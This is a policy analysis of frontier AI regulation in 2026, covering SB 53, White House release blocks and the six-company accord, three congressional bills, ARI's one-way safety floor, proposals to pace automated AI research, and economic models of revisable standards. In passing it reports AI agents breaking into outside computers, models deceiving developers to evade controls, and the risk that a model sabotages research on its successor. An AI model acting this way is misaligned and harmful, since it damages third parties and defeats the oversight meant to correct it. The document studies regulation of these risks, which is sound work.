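Defenders of SB 53 do not claim that it sets a level of safety. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, start from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. SB 53 trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check what they claim. The resulting evidence about risks can then inform later policy. AEI similarly argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives developers'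 reports.)

The exchange over Anthropic's August risk report shows how this could work. The company reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, which had access to the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. A regulator who wanted to limit AI-accelerated research would now know that the measure is disputed and roughly what the disagreement is about. But Anthropic agreed to this review voluntarily, and SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders see their unredacted evidence.

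SB 53 may also leave regulators without useful information about accidents. Developers must report a loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into another company's computers usually injures nobody, so developers may not have to report the incidents from which a regulator could learn most. The law separately covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the intrusions it disclosed. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step, and acknowledge that California will have to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents, build its capacity for evaluation, and respond to AI that improves itself. Amodei, whose company long advocated disclosure rules, now wants federal law to add mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models.

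The strategy also depends on someone using the evidence. With the 1970 exhaust limits, the evidence came after the rules. Congress set the limits, and carmakers that wanted a delay then had to show the EPA how much progress they had made. SB 53 sets no limit that a developer could ask to be excused from, so developers have much less reason to reveal how far their safeguards fall short.

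## US federal deadlines and bills in 2026

Federal officials restricted frontier developers in 2026, mostly without a law authorizing them to do so. The Trump administration held back new models from June, and in December it agreed with six companies on dates for hiring auditors and writing internal safety standards. Congress was still considering three bills that would write such powers into law. The administration's measures moved about as fast as the technology but did not specify what a safe model has to do. The bills are more specific but would take much longer to come into force.

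### Blocked releases without published criteria

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government early access to their models. He had postponed an earlier version in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order shortened model reviews from 90 days to 30. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a fifth in 30 days, so a review of that length can keep up.

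The review was formally optional. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order expressly created no licensing or approval requirement. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) interprets the timetable and the choice of agencies as signs that officials cared mainly about cybersecurity and national security.

In practice the review became much stricter. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in its plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) likewise say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before each release would formalise what the administration already does.

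Officials can change a rule like this overnight, and it can't go out of date because nobody has written it down. But developers can't build towards a requirement they have never seen, and the restrictions carry a serious penalty without setting a target or a deadline. If officials hold back a model because it is too good at breaking into computers, its developer learns what worries them, but not which safeguard would satisfy them or whether they will judge the next model the same way.

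### The September accord and the December dates

The accord that followed has deadlines but no penalty. On 29 September, after meeting with Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities": Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan built on internal controls and outside audits. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, give oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking into other systems, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

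The accord also had no dates at first. A White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, was to follow it up. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates it agreed with the companies on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
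|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

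The first deadlines fell four weeks after the companies agreed to them, and the last fell about four months after the accord. AI time horizons double in roughly four months, so this is one of the few government timetables in any country that matches the pace of the technology.

It does this partly by requiring very little. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31 because, as Stan points out, no date is set for the auditor to finish. The list does not specify what the auditor may see, what it should test, or what would count as failing. Each company writes its own "minimum" standards and only has to "aim" for a board meeting.

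According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the accord is still nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline faces no formal consequence. But the administration also holds back models, so it could in principle delay the next release of a company that ignored the accord. Companies may well be considering that possibility, but nobody has announced it as a policy.

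The government has also missed its own AI deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes a late Commerce Department review that was supposed to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission was not due to consider a national reporting standard until 90 days after Commerce identified those laws, so the late review delayed the commission too.

Nearly all the promises concern procedures that companies already know how to carry out. The exception is the aim that models should not hack into other systems. The intrusions of the summer suggest that no developer could reliably ensure this for agents with internet access. A promise to achieve it by a fixed date, with a penalty for failure, would have been close to a technology-forcing standard. What the companies promised by a fixed date was a roadmap, and each of them decides how ambitious its roadmap is.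 (Anthropic's experience with its own public goals shows that a voluntary roadmap can sometimes produce something new.)

New procedures could still prevent some accidents. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about model security went unheeded for months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team with the power to stop a test might have prevented the break-in without new technology.

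### Three bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. He also said consensus was elusive, and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

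The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly a bill can fall behind events. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with bipartisan support. It would set uniform national rules under which developers' duties, including audits and incident reports, vary with their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, another House member wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the original bill, has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support.

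Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican.

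All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. The table's last row is an inference from how each bill works.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety standard | None that binds | Approval needed before each release | Set by the government |
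| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How requirements change | Developers and verifiers update their practice | The regulator can ask more of each new model | The regulator issues new standards |

FRONTIER, like California's law, would therefore age well because it leaves the hard question to developers. MONITOR would be more demanding, but if the regulator decided case by case, developers would have to guess the standard from past approvals. Only SAFE would give them a government standard to aim at. Its sponsors say they built it to adapt as the technology changes (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

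SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision would hardly need revising, because it would apply to any kind of model. For example, a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers would have to pay for the damage. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. That helps rules keep pace with AI, because a state can act while Congress is deadlocked and can adopt stricter rules first, as California did with catalytic converters in the 1970s.

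Hashim and colleagues consider timing SAFE's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. Over those 18 months, time horizons would grow about 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

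A long wait before a technology-forcing standard takes effect can be useful. Carmakers used theirs to build factories for catalysts, but they knew the limits from the first day. If the new regulator spent most of the 18 months writing its standards, developers would have little time left to meet them. Meanwhile, the government could stop a model but could not name a standard the model could meet to be allowed through. That is roughly the present situation, except that a statute would now authorize the government to stop models.

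### ARI's one-way floor

ARI has a different plan, meant to keep safety requirements from weakening between versions. It wants every large developer to publish a safety framework, as state laws already require, and the government to decide what counts as adequate. ARI (2026) and other groups repeated this demand in a letter to Senate leaders in September.

1. Each framework covers five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator may add areas but not remove any.
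2. The regulator sets minimum standards for the frameworks.
3. It reviews those standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' research, government tests, independent studies and the findings of its inspectors.
4. Each review may raise the level of safety required but may not lower it.

Suppose the standard requires a model's safeguards to hold out against skilled testers for 100 hours, and one developer shows that its own last for 300. (The numbers are invented.) At the next review, the regulator could require 300 hours from everyone, much as Japan's Top Runner programme bases its standards on the best product on sale. It could also require 500. ARI writes that proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it", so the regulator could force developers to create new technology, but it would not have to.

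A federal minimum standard would fix a problem with voluntary frameworks, which is that companies can weaken them. If such a standard had required security against sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could not have dropped that requirement in May 2025.

The floor applies to the level of safety rather than to each technical rule. For example, a standard might require a person to approve every command an agent runs on an outside computer. If an automatic monitor later proved better at catching mistakes, the regulator could drop the human check, but only after showing that the public would be no less safe. That requires comparing two different safeguards on one scale, and existing tests are barely good enough for this. A strict regulator might keep a useless rule because nobody could prove its replacement was as good, while a lax one could describe almost any change as neutral.

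A one-way floor also makes mistakes hard to undo. A regulator that could never loosen its standards, as California did when it cut its electric car quota in 1996, might set the first ones low. The rule would bind only the regulator, so Congress could still loosen the standards itself, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Reports and emergency orders between reviews

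ARI does not set the length of the review cycle, but it recognises that AI that speeds up AI research could outpace any cycle. It therefore borrows from the rules for US-listed companies. Developers would report confidentially on the automation of their research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change.

The reports would rely on figures that an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work and the share of that work's output that a person examines. For example, a developer's agents might use 40% of its research computing power in March and 70% in June, while the share of their work that people check falls from 20% to 2%. The regulator would see this change months before it became apparent from a new model, and so would have an earlier warning than test results provide.

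A report could lead to an inspection, stricter reporting or a higher standard at the next scheduled review, but the main weakness is that it would not bring that review forward. Allowing reports to trigger an earlier review would be an easy improvement.

For dangers that can't wait, ARI proposes emergency orders. Named senior officials could halt a model's development, its use inside the company or its release, and could recall a model already in service. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during a fast court review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. That time limit matters a good deal because in the 1970s the federal appeals court took nine months to rule on the EPA's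 refusal to suspend the exhaust limits.

Critics can object that officials will use such powers to punish a company they dislike. ARI replies that its plan allows their use only under criteria in the statute and with a judge's approval, whereas the administration now blocks models on grounds it has not published. ARI's plan is better on this point, but tighter criteria also make it harder to stop a model when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is with a new danger.

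A leaked bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies". California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. They are a reasonable description of what a law should prevent, but if the government had to meet them before acting, it could not block a model that had only shown it could break into a few companies.

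The venture capitalist David Sacks, by contrast, warned that the same draft would eventually cover much smaller firms, because it treats any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) carries his post). ARI's plan largely avoids this problem by covering only developers that have passed 10^26 FLOP and also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. As computing gets cheaper, many start-ups will pass the compute threshold but not the spending threshold. Cheaper computing might also let an unusually efficient developer build a dangerous model for $90 million, so ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

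### Who controls the regulator

Much would depend on the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. ARI counts on its technical advice, and the SAFE draft would give it power over developers. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but both use its older abbreviation, CAISI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

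ARI's safeguards mainly address capture by the industry. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first, because no healthy market in private verifiers exists. If one emerged, developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and inspection teams would rotate. None of this protects the regulator from a president who wants a favoured company left alone. The one-way floor helps somewhat, because a regulator under political pressure could not lower the standards, though it could refuse to raise them.

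### Limits on the speed of development

The SAFE draft would also let the government limit the speed of AI development. The testing centre could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The centre could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

If a hypothetical rule allowed time horizons to double only once a year, they would grow 2.8-fold in 18 months instead of 32-fold. A standard that takes 18 months to write would then have a fair chance of still being useful when it took effect.

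The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the letter with four ideas in *How to pace the US frontier*. They spent less than a week on the ideas and call them tentative.

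| Limit | Example | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Use of computing power |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70% serves customers and at least 25% goes to safety work that the company publishes | Use of computing power, published code |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models researchers use |
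| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per month | Experts' risk assessments |

They would begin with the simplest and work towards the last, choosing only one of the middle two.

In the second example, only 5% of computing power remains for secret work on more capable models. The duty to publish the safety work is clever because auditors would not have to decide whether research was really about safety. A company that labelled ordinary research as safety work would be giving the results to its competitors.

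The nine-month rule resembles Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait but is about twenty times as long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models nine months old have time horizons less than a fifth as long as those of the newest models. After a 14-day wait, they are less than a tenth shorter. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

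The risk limit is stranger than it looks. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A developer that used its full allowance every month would run a yearly risk of:

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%

One percent is a lot of existential risk for one company to run legally, although the figure is only an illustration. Lifland and colleagues consider this kind of limit the best in principle, because it would reward developers for choosing methods that are safer but, say, ten times less efficient, and let them advance quickly when they could show that doing so was safe.

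The risk limit is also the only one of the four that clearly forces technology. A company can obey a pause or a limit on computing power by doing less, whereas under a risk limit it could earn the right to go faster by inventing better safeguards. But nobody can measure the risk the way the EPA measured exhaust. Lifland and colleagues admit that the assessments would be subjective, and that the scheme would therefore work badly under a malicious or incompetent government.

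Limits on growth in capabilities have a milder version of the same problem, since capability tests stop being useful within months. Limits on computing power are easier to audit, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount. Lifland and colleagues would combine the two, with fixed shares of computing power that the government adjusts whenever measured capabilities grow too fast or too slowly. This adaptive standard is sensible because auditors enforce a quantity they can count, and a rough measure of capability is good enough for deciding whether to adjust it.

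A growth limit could also entrench the leading company. If every developer may improve by only a certain percentage a year, those behind can never catch up. The regulator could avoid this by applying the limit only above a certain level of capability, but the leaders would have a strong incentive to lobby for the simpler limit that applies to everyone.

The most common objection is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably true, but the American lead still might not survive, because Chinese developers also do their own research, which a US law would not slow. That research would matter more the longer the limit lasted. Lifland and colleagues want domestic limits to become international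 as early as possible, and a domestic limit looks much easier to defend as a first step than as a permanent policy.

### Hassabis's proposed standards body

Some of the companies would prefer to build the testing system themselves. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to test frontier models, with testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

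It could probably move faster than a government department, because its staff would come from the field and it could replace an outdated test without a formal rulemaking. The obvious worry is capture, since the companies would design the tests their own models have to pass. FINRA's supporters would point out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules, and that brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. But those features come from federal law, and if the companies copied FINRA without them, any member that disliked a result could leave.

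Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Somebody also has to set measurement standards, tell the right people when a model fails, and make the developer fix the fault. ARI would let private organisations verify compliance but not help set the rules, and it explicitly rejects a "self-regulating guild". The two ideas could be combined, with the industry's body developing tests quickly and the government deciding which results a model must achieve before release.

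A US body would have no authority over foreign developers. Musk has suggested that the leading US companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have a good motive to find faults in each other's work, and this arrangement would not need a treaty. But it would require each company to show its competitors a valuable unreleased product.

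## Whether a standard still forces investment when it can be revised

A company that pays for research to meet a hard target expects the target to still apply when the research ends. An adaptive standard weakens that expectation, because the regulator says from the start that the target may change. The flexibility that helps a rule keep up with AI could therefore remove the incentive to innovate. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, often with carmakers in mind, and their models suggest that revision usually weakens the incentive without eliminating it. The effect depends largely on how likely the government is to enforce the target and on whether firms compete or act together.

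### One firm's decision

Suppose that a developer can spend $200 million on research that would let it meet a new safety standard on time. If it misses the standard and the government enforces it, the developer loses $1 billion. It puts the chance of enforcement at 30%. (All the numbers are invented.) If the target is certain to stay the same, the research is worth:

0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million

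This is more than the research costs, so the developer invests. It would do so at any chance of enforcement above 20%.

Now suppose there is also a 60% chance that the regulator changes the target before the deadline, and that a change would leave the research worth only a quarter as much:

$300 million × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = $165 million

The developer no longer invests. The regulator only wanted to keep the rule up to date, but the rule has stopped forcing anything. If the chance of enforcement rises to 50%, the research is worth:

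$500 million × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) = $275 million

With a changeable target, the developer invests only if the chance of enforcement is at least 36%, compared with 20% for a fixed one. So a regulator that wants to revise its targets has to make its threat of enforcement more believable. A bigger penalty would also work, but at a 30% chance of enforcement, the loss from missing the standard would have to be just over $1.2 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to matter here.

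Firms can also disagree about how likely the same law is to be enforced. *Regulator credibility*, a blog post, quotes a passage reporting Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may not have invested in emission controls because it doubted that the government would enforce the 1970 limits, while Ford and General Motors invested heavily. In the example, a developer that saw a 15% chance of enforcement would not invest even if the target never moved.

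The speed of AI discourages investment by making a revision more likely and probably making old research less useful afterwards. But AI may also make the research cheaper. If the same work cost $100 million, the developer would invest even if it were worth only $165 million.

### Governments that would rather grant relief

The example treats the chance of enforcement as fixed, but a firm can lower it by doing too little. Carmakers installed pollution controls in the 1970s, even though *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) starts from an argument that no technology-forcing standard should ever work. According to this argument, if carmakers have not invested by the deadline, enforcement will cost the whole country a great deal, so a sensible government will relax the standard. Carmakers will foresee this and never invest. Since they did invest, the argument must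 leave something out.

Kleit answers by treating the agency and the president as separate actors. The agency always wants to enforce the standard, because the members of Congress who oversee it fought for that standard and influence its budget. The president considers the cost to everyone and may want to grant relief, but the firm does not know whether he is strong enough to overrule the agency.

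The game has two rounds. In each, the firm decides how much to improve its product early. The government then confirms or relaxes the standard, and the firm closes any remaining gap with late changes, which usually cost more. For example, a carmaker short of its fuel-economy target can restrict sales of its larger cars. The president has a reason to refuse relief in the first round, because granting it would show the firm that he is in charge, and the firm would then make no early improvements in the second.

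In this game the firm either complies or misses the standard by a wide margin. A near miss would be pointless, because even a strong president, one with the power to grant relief, would let the agency enforce the standard. When late changes cost no more than early ones and the president cares about the future as much as the firm does, the firm complies only if it thinks the chance of a strong president is below about 55%. When late changes cost six times as much, that limit falls to 43%. The higher cost hurts a firm that has not prepared, but it also makes the government less willing to enforce. If the president cares little about the next round, perhaps because an election is close, the limit falls to between 15% and 20%.

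Kleit concludes that governments may need to be less "reasonable" to make such standards work. Kleit's model has only one firm, whose costs everybody knows, so the exact percentages mean little. But its main point applies to frontier AI in the United States, where the White House decides which AI models to hold back. A developer has good reason to believe that this president can grant relief. An agency with a legal duty to enforce would be more credible, even if it sometimes made worse decisions.

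Committing to a standard in advance also has a drawback. *Regulatory commitment versus non-commitment* (Theilen and Tomori, 2023) models a market where some firms make petrol cars and others make electric ones. If the regulator fixes the emission standard before the petrol carmakers invest, there is less pollution and people buy more electric cars. But if the damage from pollution is severe, society does better when the regulator sets the standard after they invest, partly because people buy more cars in total. The model assumes that damage rises smoothly with emissions and includes nothing like a sudden catastrophe, so it doesn't show that regulators should stay flexible about AI because its dangers are severe.

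### Hiding progress to avoid a stricter target

Regulators can also tighten a target because a firm has done well. A developer whose safeguards withstand 300 hours of attack may therefore prefer to show only 100. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the example, suppose success would lead to a stricter target later, which would cost the developer $150 million to meet. The research is then worth only $150 million, even if the present target is fixed, so the developer does not invest.

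Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, found that an industry that decides on research jointly will do too little of it if the regulator cannot tell how inventive the industry is. Puller (2006) summarises that result in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* and examines what happens when firms compete. In his game, the regulator announces a standard, the firms do research to make compliance cheaper, and the regulator may then revise the standard based on the results. The table gives his figures for one set of assumptions. The standard is the share of harm that firms must remove from each product, and research is in arbitrary units.

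| Firms | Regulator | Research | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Keeps to its first standard | 0.12 | 90% |
| One | Can revise it | 0 | 77% |
| Two | Keeps to its first standard | 0.10 | 98% |
| Two | Can revise it | 0.08 | 97% |

A single firm does no research if the regulator can revise the standard. With two firms, the power to revise makes little difference, because a firm that holds back risks letting its rival get ahead. The rival's success would persuade the regulator to tighten the standard, and the firm that held back would find it more expensive to comply.

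Puller thinks this may explain why DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. DuPont had spent more than $400 million on substitutes, and smaller manufacturers were far behind. Japan's Top Runner programme also gives this kind of advantage to the firm with the best product on sale, because that firm is well placed to meet a target based on its own product.

Several companies compete closely at the frontier of AI, so Puller's two-firm case looks more relevant than his monopoly case. But the result depends on innovations being hard to copy. If each firm gets 40% of the benefit of its rival's research, research falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% it stops. Safety methods may be easy to copy once a developer describes them, and many people want developers to publish them. Publication spreads good safeguards sooner, but it also gives developers less reason to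 invent them to get ahead of rivals.

Patents could restore that reason, but they would also give a developer a motive to get its own patented safeguard written into an AI standard. Puller describes a similar case in which the oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for patents. The state's new standard overlapped with those patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

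Firms can also agree not to compete, as the Justice Department accused American carmakers of doing in its 1969 case over pollution controls. The charge included an agreement not to compete in buying patents (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, 1970). The companies settled without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, 1982).

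European officials found something similar forty years later. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) concerns the conduct of five German carmakers between June 2009 and October 2014, while they were developing a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports the EU competition chief as saying that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust more than the law required and colluded to restrict its use. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen Group €875 million. Fear of stricter rules would explain such conduct, but so would a wish to save money.

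The leading AI companies could usefully share testing methods through the joint body they have discussed, but they should not be able to use it to agree on what they tell the government about how much safety is feasible.

### How soon to tighten

The regulator can reduce the ratchet effect by waiting before it tightens the standard. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, studies a regulator that must tighten its standard when a better technology appears but can choose how long to wait. Both the regulated firm and an outside inventor are looking for that technology.

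In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $100 million a year to meet today's standard. A new method would cut this to $60 million, but would also lead the regulator to adopt a stricter standard, which would cost $90 million a year to meet with the new method and $180 million without it. If the firm invents the method itself, it saves $40 million a year until the regulator tightens the standard, and only $10 million a year afterwards, compared with what it spends today. It therefore does more research if it expects a long delay before the standard is tightened.

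An outside inventor, by contrast, would like the regulator to adopt the new standard at once. It can charge the firm up to $40 million a year for the method under the old standard and up to $90 million under the new one, because the firm then needs the method more.

So delay encourages the regulated firm to invest and discourages outsiders. Heyes argues that a slow agency is not necessarily incompetent or captured by industry. For AI, this suggests that a fast review cycle would suit independent companies that sell safeguards or monitoring tools, while a slower one would reward research by the developers. But a long delay is more dangerous when models change every few months, and outside suppliers can help only if developers give them enough access to build something that works.

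### Reviews that agencies promised

There is little evidence on how often regulators revise their rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 initiatives, looking for US programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also gathered new evidence for that purpose. They found five, which covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

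Six of the others were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had happened. Other programmes were incomplete. The road safety agency, for instance, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which they had used the studies to change a rule.

Even the best programme, the EPA's five-yearly review of its air quality standards, ran late, and the agency began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The reviews did change the rules. For example, the EPA first limited all visible soot and dust in the air, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm.

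Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but that progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the goals of review and the institutions that carry it out. For example, an official who wants to remove irrelevant rules needs a different kind of review from one who wants to learn how to write better rules.

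McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies avoid reopening rules. One is the commitment problem, since officials doubted whether it was fair to make firms comply with a rule that might soon be softened or removed. Reviews also use up money that agencies need for new rules, and a change of mind can look like weakness. Regulated firms do not push for reviews either, perhaps because they would rather keep a poor rule than have a change upset their plans.

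A developer that knew this history might cut its estimate of the chance of a change from 60% to 20%. The research would then be worth $255 million, and the developer would invest. The adaptive standard would succeed in forcing technology only because nobody expected it to adapt. That success would also be fragile, because a review that starts whenever a court orders one is harder to plan for than a review on a fixed date.

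The survey is limited because McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking around and studied whether rules changed, not whether firms invested less as a result. But they also noticed that planned reviews can encourage research, a benefit that the commitment models leave out. If everyone treats a rule as final, researchers have little reason to study whether it is right. With further reviews of the particle standard due, Congress paid for extra research, and a ten-year programme followed. For AI, where much about the dangers is unknown, the extra research could be worth some loss of commitment.

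All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. After an air accident, for example, one body investigates the cause and another regulates the aircraft. The same separation might reassure AI developers that a target had changed because of new evidence, not because a rival had lobbied for it.

### Four ways to keep the incentive

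A regulator can try to keep a standard flexible while still forcing investment. The table shows how four designs might change the original example, in which the chance of enforcement was 30% and the research cost $200 million.

| Design | Assumed change | Value of research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adaptive standard | None | $165 million |
| Fixed goal, changing tests | Research keeps 80% of its value after a change | $264 million |
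| Triggers set in advance | Research keeps all its value but costs $250 million | $300 million |
| One-way floor | The target can no longer be loosened | $255 million |
| No release until the standard is met | Chance of enforcement rises to 50% | $275 million |

The developer invests under all four designs, but only because the assumptions are favourable. Each of them could fail for AI.

The law might set a permanent goal, such as that an agent must not enter a computer system without permission, while the regulator replaces the tests every six months. Research that really makes agents respect such limits should help them pass any fair test. In the example, the developer invests as long as its research keeps at least 44% of its value after the tests change.

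A standard that can be revised still forces investment only if its goal is precise. If the law only requires models to be "safe", developers have to aim for whatever the test measures, so each new test changes their target. Even a precise goal can miss a new harm. The EPA's aim of protecting health never changed, but a factory that had bought filters for coarse dust might have had a problem when the limit moved to fine particles. AI regulators would probably face such a shift much sooner than the EPA did.

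A standard can set the triggers for its revisions in advance. For example, it might require safeguards to stop 90% of a set of attacks now, and 99% once any model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack. The developer knows both targets from the beginning and can prepare for them. In the table, this costs an extra $50 million but protects the whole value of the research.

Developers' incentives depend on what triggers a revision. If better safeguards trigger it, developers will hide them, which is the ratchet effect again. If more capable models trigger it, developers have no reason to hide good safeguards, but they have a reason to make their models look weaker. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when duties rise with assessed risk, firms reduce their formal exposure instead of the harm, for instance by moving functions to another organisation or country. An AI developer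 could keep its strongest model for internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that outsiders can notice progress in a model they can use, but have no such access to an internal one. A revision triggered by capability might therefore come too late or never.

**A one-way floor.** To see the effect of a floor like ARI's, split the 60% chance of a change into two equal parts. In one, the regulator drops the target and the research becomes worthless. In the other, it tightens the target and the research keeps half its value. Together these give the original average of a quarter. A one-way floor rules out the first possibility, so the target now has a 70% chance of staying the same:

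$300 million × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = $255 million

If the developer had feared only a stricter target, the floor would not help. It could even worsen the ratchet effect, because a developer that reveals a better safeguard can never get the old requirement back. Inspectors inside the company would make such a safeguard harder to hide.

A regulator that cannot lower a standard may stop enforcing it. If the chance of enforcement fell from 30% to 20%, the research would be worth only $170 million, so the developer would not invest.

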